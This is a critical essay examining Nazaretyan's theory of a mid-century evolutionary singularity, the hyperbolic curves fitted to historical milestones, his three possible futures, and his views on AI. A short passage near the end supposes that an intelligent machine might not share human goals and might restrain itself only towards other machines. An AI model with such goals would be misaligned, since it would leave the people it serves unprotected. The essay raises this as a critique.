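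Korotayev did the same with the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts, which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled. It has 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, and the best fit was

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

With the numerator rounded to 2, the rate is 2/200 in 1829, or one transition per century, and 2/2000 in AD 29, or one per millennium. The rate rises tenfold each time the time left until 2029 shrinks tenfold.

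This formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates (R² = 0.999), compared with 28% for an exponential. Korotayev shows that Kurzweil was mistaken in calling the acceleration exponential. When the rate doubles, its acceleration quadruples under this formula but only doubles in exponential growth. The formula's curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, while an exponential never does.

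Nazaretyan called the same pattern a "logarithmic law", and the name comes from the way Panov drew it. Panov wrote the date of transition number *n* as

$$t_n = t^* - \frac{T}{a^n}$$

where *T* is the length of the whole process and *a* is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the last. He found *a* = 2.67. If one plots the logarithm of the time remaining against the transition's number, the points fall on a straight line. Plotted against calendar time, the rate follows a hyperbola. To see why, suppose that the current interval is *I* and each later one is *a* times shorter. The time left is then *I* + *I*/*a* + *I*/*a*² and so on, which adds up to *I* × *a*/(*a* − 1). The rate, 1/*I*, is therefore a constant divided by the time left. Any list whose intervals shrink by a steady factor will produce a hyperbola, whatever the events on it.

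### Where "mid-century" comes from

The researchers did not reach the "unanimous" result that Nazaretyan attributed to them, a singularity around the middle of the 21st century. According to Korotayev, Snooks calculated no singularity. Panov calculated a date of 2004, plus or minus 15 years, a range that has already passed. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is close to mid-century, but he based it on a forecast of computing power, not on a fit to this curve. Korotayev's own fits give 2027 and 2029.

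Such differences are easy to produce because the date depends almost entirely on the last few turning points. Moving the singularity from 2027 to 2050 changes its distance from the first farmers by about 0.2 per cent, and its distance from the dinosaurs by far less. In a rough calculation that assumes the intervals keep shrinking by the same factor, turning points in 1835, 1950 and 1991 lead to a singularity in about 2014. Replacing 1991 with 2003, when the Human Genome Project was completed, moves the date to 2048. Nazaretyan's mid-century date therefore depends on a judgement about which recent events to count, and data from the earlier four billion years of evolution cannot settle it.

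Panov was more cautious than Nazaretyan about what the curve could show. He called it a description rather than a theory of evolution, and said it could not support "any serious prediction of evolution into far future". He did extend it backwards as a hypothesis. The extended curve implied that the chemistry leading to life took 5 to 7 billion years, but on Earth it seems to have taken less than 0.2 billion. To explain the difference, Panov proposed that the chemistry had happened on older planets, from which life spread through the Galaxy. That could be true, but if such a large discrepancy can be explained this way, the curve is hard to refute.

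### Crises on schedule

Nazaretyan also inferred the cause of the great crises from the curve. In *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"; Nazaretyan, 2013), he observes that for billions of years continents drifted, volcanoes erupted, meteorites fell and the climate swung, and that humans later added their free will, yet the global crises came "as if on schedule". Random external events could not follow a schedule, so he concluded that the causes must be internal. He called the decisive events endo-exogenous crises, a term that covers his anthropogenic crises and others that a system brings on itself.

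Panov allows each date on the curve to move by up to 30 per cent of its distance from the present, so the dinosaurs could have died out at any time between 86 and 46 million years ago and still fit. Their extinction is an especially difficult case for Nazaretyan because geologists have strong evidence that an asteroid caused it. If an event with an external cause can fit the curve, then fitting the curve does not prove that an event's cause was internal. Nazaretyan could answer that the asteroid only finished off a biosphere already in crisis, but he would need fossil evidence of that crisis, because the extinction's place on the curve does not show that there was one.

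The argument is also partly circular. Sergei Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* ("Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses and Forecast"), prints a letter in which Panov explains that he chose his events using criteria Nazaretyan had devised. Under these criteria, a transition needs an old leader and a new one, such as hunting and farming. The new leader must have existed beforehand as redundant variety, and the old one must survive in a reduced role. The crisis must come from the activity of the old leader, not from "some random fall of a meteorite". Because the criteria exclude crises with external causes, the resulting list cannot be used as evidence that the causes were internal.

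### How independent were the calculations?

Korotayev was sceptical of these lists at first and still has many complaints about their events and dates, but the agreement between the two lists persuaded him. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Modis used only works in English, while most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

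That is good evidence that Modis and Panov did not copy each other, but it doesn't establish the three independent discoveries that Nazaretyan described. The Kurzweil series that Korotayev analysed is Modis's series, so the two count as one discovery. Panov's references include Nazaretyan's 2004 book on crises, and Nazaretyan supplied the criteria, so the curve he cited in support of his theory was based on a list that the theory had helped to select. Panov also cites Snooks's 1996 work and presents his own result as a more precise version of it.

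Lists with separate references can also still draw on the same information, because Russian and Western textbooks share a geological timescale and a broadly similar outline of human history. Both compilers were writing shortly after 2000 and ended their lists in the 1990s. A series of shrinking intervals that ends in the 1990s will usually point to a date a few decades later, so it is less surprising than it looks that the fits gave 2027 and 2029. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams tried a similar calculation in 1909 and got 2025 in one version and 1921 in another.

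### What other lists would show

Tsirel, of the St Petersburg Mining Institute, invented lists of events to test how much the choice of events matters. In one, the ratio between neighbouring intervals varied at random from 1.45 to 10.25, and in another from 1.26 to 13.86. Both still fitted a hyperbola extremely well, with an exponent close to 1. In a third list, some intervals grew longer towards the present, and the fit was only slightly worse. Doubling or halving the number of events changed little except the constant in the numerator.

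These tests make Korotayev's R² of 0.999 much less persuasive. His rates span about eight orders of magnitude, so errors of 20 or 30 per cent in the intervals barely affect it. Almost any list of this kind also produces an exponent near 1, the result that impressed him most. Tsirel adds that clustering events around 1900, or in antiquity, could produce equally good curves whose singularities passed long ago.

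He suspects that the shrinking factor reflects human perception. People confidently judge two things to be of different orders of size when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times larger, and geologists often divide rocks and time by similar factors. A historian looking back may therefore space "major" events in the same way. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) placed his own revolutions at intervals that shrink by a factor of 2 instead of 2.67 and got much the same result, with history converging around 2040.

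Compilers also cover recent events in more detail. Tsirel points out that the early entries in biological history mark new kingdoms and phyla, while later ones mark new families and species, yet all count equally. When he used the standard geological periods instead, he found a slowdown before the Cambrian, a roughly constant pace from the Cambrian to the Jurassic, and acceleration from the Cretaceous to the present.

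Some of Panov's dates are wrong. He puts the first great rise of oxygen at 1.5 billion years ago, but geologists put it at about 2.4 billion. With that correction, the second interval on his list is longer than the first. He also dates Acheulean stone hand-axes to 400,000 years ago, though they are about 1.7 million years old. Most of Modis's milestones average a cluster of events, as he explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). As a result, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has a date of 54.6 million years ago in the list that Korotayev used, more than 11 million years too late.

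Panov's best defence is that he chose the events by explicit criteria, which Tsirel himself calls excellent. But Tsirel doubts that the events meet them. The claim that each crisis came from the previous leader's activity is at best a plausible guess, and for some events a shaky one. The shortage of wood that encouraged English steam power, for example, was hardly a crisis of world civilisation. A fair test would be to give the criteria to several historians and palaeontologists who had not seen the curve, and compare their lists. Tsirel accepts that evolution has accelerated, but he thinks it did so unevenly, with long pauses, and that the smooth curve exaggerates the acceleration.

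### Infinity or slowdown

No real quantity becomes infinite, and one that grows along a hyperbola can leave the curve before the date it predicts, as world population did. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since AD 1 had followed almost exactly the hyperbola that Korotayev later fitted to the turning points. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population left the curve around 1970, as birth rates fell. The predicted day has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

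According to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), population growth had left a hyperbolic curve before, one that would have reached infinity in 104 BC if it had continued. Tsirel also fitted hyperbolas to imaginary population histories, with an industrial revolution in ancient Rome, in Song China, or in Japan during the present millennium. The fit was about as good as for the real figures, and sometimes better.

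Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, suggests that the hyperbolic growth may have moved from population to technology and "human potential". This is possible, but he concedes that human potential is hard to measure. Without a measure, his suggestion preserves the curve by applying it to something other than population.

Korotayev reads the singularity as an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He thinks the turn came early, as it did for population, and dates the change in population and economic growth to about 1973. With Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, he had earlier found a singularity of 2005 in estimates of world output, which also did not become infinite. He criticises Nazaretyan for taking the singularity literally, which is not quite fair, because Nazaretyan wrote that evolution on Earth could not continue as before.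 Both expect the old pattern to end, but Nazaretyan expects a turning point as large as the origin of life, while Korotayev expects change to slow down.

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil borrowed, never accepted Kurzweil's conclusion. He treats every milestone as equally important and measures its complexity by dividing that importance by the time to the next one. David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory explains in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that the result could be either the first half of an S-shaped curve or a series ending in a singularity. Modis chose the S-curve, partly because he thinks societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with deadly car accidents and AIDS. This argument resembles Nazaretyan's balance.

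In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) tested the two readings against events. If acceleration had continued, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next one at about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. The hyperbola fitted to Panov's list matches recent events no better than the accelerating trend does. Counted from 1991, it predicts transitions in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, but it is hard to find four events since 1991 on the scale of farming or printing. However, historians may need decades to recognise a turning point, so a recent gap in the list is weak evidence of a slowdown.

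Modis has since revised his forecast. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as a milestone already reached, about as important as the internet, and expects the next around 2050–2052. AI therefore came well before 2033, the date he had predicted from his slowing curve.

Others expect a slowdown for different reasons. LePoire, as Korotayev quotes him, points to costly energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the expense of looking after the environment. Leonid Grinin, who studies revolutions in production, expects another burst of technological growth in the middle decades of this century, followed by a slowdown as populations age.

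The pace of AI progress in 2026 counts against any claim that technology as a whole has already slowed. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for generations, and they now do a growing share of the research that improves them. But a few years of very fast progress look much the same on the steep part of an S-curve as on a hyperbola. Panov's chart also shows reorganisations of the whole biosphere or society, not progress in one technology. By his criteria, AI would qualify only if the old way of life had caused a global crisis and a new one had taken the lead in resolving it, and nobody can yet know whether that is the case.

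## Three possible futures and the debt to Russian cosmism

Nazaretyan thought the acceleration had to end around the middle of this century, but he could not infer from the curve what would follow. He called the turning point a polyfurcation, a point at which a system's path can branch in more than two directions. He distinguished three attractors, which in his usage are states the system may tend towards after branching.

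The simple attractor is decline. People might fight wars with cheap new weapons, ruin the environment or degenerate biologically. The decline could take from several days to millennia, and most people would hardly notice it begin. Earth would eventually become like the Moon or Mars, with no minds or living matter.

The collapse of civilisation would not leave the planet lifeless. Life has survived asteroid impacts and near-total glaciation, and microbes live kilometres underground. Astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and Nazaretyan gives no reason why a human collapse would make it uninhabitable much sooner.

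The horizontal attractor is a long halt in which people move the core of their activity into virtual reality. In his 2013 article, Nazaretyan compared it to the "bright communist tomorrow" of Soviet promises. He thought it a temporary compromise, because a civilisation that stops developing can no longer extend its control over nature and must age along with its planet and its star. According to the peace-journalism site Transcend (2022), which summarises *Nonlinear Future*, Panov leaned towards this outcome. He expected science to solve global problems without the losses of earlier crises, so the curve would flatten.

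Nazaretyan dismissed the halt too quickly. If it lasted as long as the Sun allowed, it would be longer than the time animals have existed. Elsewhere he defended progress only as a means of survival, and by that standard a halt of a billion years would be a success.

The vertical attractor is a passage to a cosmic stage, in which minds gain influence over matter far beyond Earth. Nazaretyan expected these minds to need new bodies, perhaps part human and part machine, and warned that the change would not be idyllic. He found this future the hardest to describe, and compared describing it to explaining farming to hunter-gatherers.

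Nazaretyan borrowed the word "attractor" from mathematics, where a system's equations determine which states it tends towards. He had no such equations for civilisation. His attractors sort scenarios without assigning them probabilities. They also leave out an obvious fourth possibility, a severe collapse followed by recovery, which has happened to many regional societies.

### What he took from the cosmists

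Russian cosmism is a tradition that gives humanity an active role in shaping the cosmos. Its founder, the 19th-century librarian Nikolai Fedorov, wanted science to resurrect the dead and settle them on other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, wrote that humanity could not stay in its cradle, Earth, forever. In his 2005 paper, Nazaretyan named both men, along with the Germans Fichte and Humboldt, as thinkers who had dared to argue that mind would leave its "cradle planet". He objected that they assumed the cosmos had no history before humans.

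He borrowed more from the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who helped to develop the idea of the noosphere, a planet shaped by mind. To show that animals had become more intelligent, Nazaretyan used Vernadsky's "coefficient of cephalization", an anatomical measure of brain development in vertebrates. With today's fauna set at 1, the fauna of 25 million years ago scores 0.5 and that of 67 million years ago 0.25. But the two men disagreed on the question that mattered most to Nazaretyan, which was whether evolution extends beyond the Solar System. Vernadsky did not extend it that far. He believed that the universe was infinite and unchanging, and that life on Earth was a local phenomenon that would fade.

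Nazaretyan took an ethical rule from the writer Vladimir Odoyevsky, whom he also counted as a cosmist. The rule is to ask how an event is useful first to humankind, then to one's country, then to family and friends, and last to oneself. Nazaretyan placed it at the head of his plan for cosmopolitan education.

Nazaretyan also credited cosmism with influencing the astrophysicists Igor Novikov and Andrei Linde and the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre, who thought that civilisation might affect the future of the universe. But he noted that the physicist David Deutsch held the same view and had apparently never heard of the cosmists. If Deutsch could reach it independently, the resemblance alone does not show that Novikov or Linde owed it to cosmism.

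The same caution applies to Nazaretyan. He openly admired the cosmists and shared their hope, but he traced his theory of systems far from equilibrium to others, including the Russian philosopher Alexander Bogdanov and the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine. He did not adopt Fedorov's idea that people have a duty to resurrect their ancestors, and he thought most civilisations failed, whereas Tsiolkovsky believed that perfect beings already filled the universe. Nazaretyan had set out his cosmic argument in *Intelligence in the Universe* in 1991, more than a decade before Panov published his curve, so the curve added a date to a turning point he already expected.

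Nazaretyan's tie to the Russia 2045 movement is better documented. Dmitry Itskov founded the movement in 2011 to pursue radical life extension. Its "Avatar" project was to begin with a robot controlled by a human brain and end with a body resembling a hologram. Tuchina (2012) reported in *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»* ("International Congress 'Global Future 2045'") that Nazaretyan's research centre organised a congress with the movement in Moscow in February 2012, and that he co-chaired it. About 1,500 people attended.

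Nazaretyan co-chaired the congress, but that does not make him a follower of the movement, and his speech was much darker than Itskov's. Itskov spoke of immortality and expansion into space, while Nazaretyan suggested that every civilisation has a limit beyond which it destroys itself, and that Earth's civilisation was very close to that limit. But he agreed with the movement that humans would have to change their bodies to survive. Some forecasts at the congress were far too optimistic. The neuroinformatics specialist Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky expected a full-scale working model of the brain by 2021 at the latest, but nobody had built one by then.

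### How far can mind control matter?

Nazaretyan's case for a cosmic future starts with the psychology of problem-solving. A constant in one model of a situation can become a controllable variable in a wider model. For example, water in an open pot at sea level boils at 100 °C, but a cook who knows that the boiling point depends on pressure can raise it to about 120 °C by clamping down the lid. Nazaretyan wrote that engineers had solved hundreds of supposedly insoluble problems in this way without breaking any law of nature. He concluded that the control of matter and energy might have no limit.

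The examples support a weaker conclusion, that people often mistake a practical obstacle for a law of nature. Wider theories have also revealed new limits. Newton's mechanics allowed any speed, but Einstein's relativity ruled out travel faster than light. Thermodynamics ruled out perpetual motion machines. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today could reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see, even at the speed of light. Nazaretyan could reply that a still wider theory might make the expansion controllable. But he could give that answer to any limit, so no discovery in physics could count against his claim.

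If control has no limit, powerful civilisations should be visible across the sky, but astronomers have found no sign of one. This is the Fermi paradox. Nazaretyan explained it with a premise he attributed to systems theory, that "all of the possible events do happen". He concluded that evolution must have started in many places and taken every possible course, ending in some kind of failure on most planets. He proposed a "universal natural selection" in which only civilisations whose restraint keeps pace with their power, and perhaps only one of them, reach the cosmic stage.

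The premise is false for a finite universe. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and nearly all of them will never occur in any game. An infinite universe with enough variety would realise every possibility somewhere, but perhaps so far away that we could learn nothing from it about our own sky.

Nazaretyan's argument depended on life being common, because if life were rare, the silence would need no special explanation. He thought a living cell was too improbable to have arisen more than once, and that meteorites had carried life from a single source to every suitable planet in the Galaxy within about 200 million years. The planetary scientist Jay Melosh calculated in 2003 that probably not one rock from Earth or its rocky neighbours had ever landed on a similar planet around another star. Rocks would have passed between stars more easily while the Sun was still in the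 crowded cluster where it formed, but that would have spread life only to nearby stars.

If life did not spread in this way, the rarity of civilisations is enough to explain the silence. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in 2018 that, given how little scientists know about the origins of life and intelligence, humanity could easily be alone in the Galaxy. Searches have also covered only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible signals. A civilisation living peacefully in virtual reality would be as silent as a dead one, so even on Nazaretyan's own terms we cannot tell from the silence how often civilisations destroy themselves.

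His claim about restraint also needs separate support. A brutal world dictatorship might survive by crushing every rival, and a civilisation that had settled several stars could lose one settlement in a war without dying out. Panov, as Transcend quotes him, also noted that in earlier crises the less flexible parts of humanity could be lost while others took the lead, but the coming crisis would affect a single planetary civilisation, with no other to take over.

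Nazaretyan also considered a bleaker possibility, that the laws of psychology might be stricter than those of physics. A mind might be able to move stars but not control its own aggression, in which case every civilisation would destroy itself before reaching the cosmic stage.

### The need for an enemy

He took that possibility seriously because of the part enemies have played in human solidarity. Tribes, churches, nations and classes kept the peace among their members by turning aggression on outsiders. Service to the group and hatred of its enemies also gave people a purpose in life. When one creed spread so widely that it had few outsiders left, its followers split into sects or nations that fought each other. Uniting against enemies worked as long as the damage stayed local, but with modern weapons it could destroy everybody.

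Nazaretyan thought the habit had a basis in the brain. In his account, the neurons that produce fear and anger become easier to excite after long inactivity, so people in peaceful times unconsciously look for conflict, and then for an ideology to justify it. Sport, art and computer games relieve this urge until people grow bored with them. He had hoped that virtual battles would relieve it more effectively, but by 2017 he admitted that he might have underestimated the swings of public mood.

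This resembles Lorenz's view that aggression builds up like pressure until something releases it, which most psychologists now reject. In a 2002 experiment, Brad Bushman had angry students hit a punchbag while thinking about the person who had provoked them. Afterwards they were angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly. If venting aggression does not reduce it, virtual battles are unlikely to work, but there is also less reason to think that peace is dangerous. Sweden, for instance, has not fought a war of its own since 1814. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argues that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility to others, although competition and fear can easily turn attachment into hostility.

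Nazaretyan was undecided about whether a change of body would free minds from the periodic craving for fear and anger. In 2013 he thought that joining brains to information systems might do so, but in 2017 he suspected that even human-machine minds would need an enemy to hold their groups together. He had no evidence either way, since no such minds existed. The suspicion also fits poorly with his explanation that the craving comes from idle neurons, because a mind without those neurons should not have it.

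### Teaching a common cause

His proposed alternative was a common cause, a shared task with no hated opponent. Muzafer Sherif ran the classic experiment on such tasks at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. He divided 22 boys into two groups and set them against each other in competitions until they raided each other's cabins. He then gave them problems that they could solve only together, such as a blocked water supply, and the hostility faded. The historian Gina Perry later showed that Sherif had abandoned a similar experiment the year before, when the boys refused to turn on each other. The 1954 experiment is therefore poor evidence that groups naturally become enemies, though the boys' later cooperation still counts in favour of common tasks.

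Nazaretyan's political examples were the compromises of the 1960s, above all the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He could have added the eradication of smallpox, on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War. These cases show that a common cause can unite enemies without requiring them to give up their national loyalties first.

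The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 supports the same conclusion. In a passage of *Nonlinear Future* that Transcend quotes, Nazaretyan describes how two practical men, the American journalist John Scali and the Soviet intelligence officer Alexander Feklisov, helped to save civilisation by talking in a restaurant. Historians now think their talks had little effect, and that the settlement depended on a bargain between the two governments, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and Khrushchev led rival states, and both drew back because they feared war between them.

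Writing for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, Nazaretyan proposed an international network of clubs and public universities, perhaps under UNESCO. Students would first learn how the cosmos, life and humanity form a single history, then study the dangers each new technology brought and the changes in values that contained them. The last part would cover global scenarios, with exercises meant to show that people can find solidarity and purpose without an enemy or a God. He thought young politicians might join out of ambition, since the first to campaign beyond "national interests" would win international support. Preparation would take about six months, and the full campaign could start a year later.

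Some people identify with humanity as a whole. Sam McFarland and colleagues developed a scale to measure this in 2012 and found that people who score highly care more about human rights and humanitarian needs. But Nazaretyan offered no evidence that a course could produce such an outlook, let alone that the outlook would survive a war or an election. By his own account, great thinkers had taught universal solidarity for 2,500 years and the public had seldom been ready to adopt it. If he was right that the crisis was only decades away, his remedy was probably too slow.

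Nazaretyan himself was pessimistic. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century, which matched Nazaretyan's estimate at the time. By 2017 Nazaretyan considered those odds too optimistic. He cited the turn for the worse after 2011, the declining quality of political leaders, and cheap new weapons that governments were losing control of. He gave no new figure, and neither he nor Rees had calculated the earlier one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 1 per cent. These figures don't refute Rees's estimate, because his concerned the survival of civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying.

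### Mutations and the human brain

Nazaretyan also saw a biological danger in the success of modern medicine. Since most children now survive, natural selection removes fewer harmful mutations, and each generation depends more on artificial conditions. He wrote that, by linear extrapolation, this could irreversibly damage human brains around the middle of the 21st century. He cited no source for the calculation, and in the 2018 paper he blamed linear extrapolation for most failed forecasts.

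Two of Nazaretyan's background figures are wrong. He says that only a third of English children lived past the age of five in the early 19th century, but about two-thirds did. He also says that life expectancy has grown fourfold in two hundred years, but in England it has roughly doubled, from about 40 years to just over 80.

The underlying worry is reasonable. The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2010 that accumulating mutations could substantially reduce human fitness in industrial societies over the next few centuries. But he did not expect much effect within one or two generations, and Nazaretyan's 2017 paper appeared only about one generation before 2050. Roughly half the people who will be alive in 2050 had already been born when he wrote the paper.

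Intelligence test scores show no sign of the damage either. Average scores rose for most of the 20th century while child mortality was falling. Norwegian scores later declined, but Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both the rise and the decline also appeared between brothers, which points to environmental causes. Genetic medicine may be worth developing for other reasons, but the mutation argument gives no grounds for expecting a crisis by mid-century.

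### Nazaretyan on artificial intelligence

Nazaretyan feared technology, but he welcomed machine minds because he thought human biology was failing. In the 2013 article, he wrote that the history of "biological" humans would end this century and that the main question was how. He considered a war between humans and cyborgs good material for films but implausible.

He gave two reasons. The first was that human minds are already artificial, because language and culture shape even the simplest sensations, so a change of material need not be a dramatic break. The second was that intelligence and morality develop together. Societies with more power than restraint had destroyed themselves, so the intelligence that survived carried the "memory" of those disasters, and he saw no reason to expect it to lose this memory in a new body.

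The second reason conflicts with his own theory. If intelligence reliably brought restraint, the balance would maintain itself, and his history would not contain so many clever societies that perished. An AI system can learn about past catastrophes from books without caring whether it causes another. Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Even if a machine needed restraint to survive, it might restrain itself only towards other machines, which would not protect people.

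In 2014 Nazaretyan reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues, for the journal *Minds and Machines*. The book has sections on artificial superintelligence, the dangers it might pose, posthuman minds and sceptical arguments. The review's short reference list includes his own *Nonlinear Future* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

There is little evidence that anyone applied the balance hypothesis to AI in 2025 or 2026, but related ideas are in circulation. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom. This is close to Nazaretyan's diagnosis, though Ord reached it through moral philosophy and the study of existential risk.

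In Russia, the Sretensky Club continues the work of Sergei Kurdyumov, a founder of Russian synergetics. Inna Birich describes the club's November 2025 Moscow conference in *Три образа будущего* ("Three Visions of the Future"). The club's members also look for attractors that could sustain life on Earth, and Birich says the ethical structure of AI is still an open question. The club hopes for a civilisation centred on human beings and living nature, and Birich counts plans to turn people into cyborgs among the troubling signs of the present. Nazaretyan, by contrast, thought humanity had escaped each crisis by moving further from nature, and he expected it to do so again.
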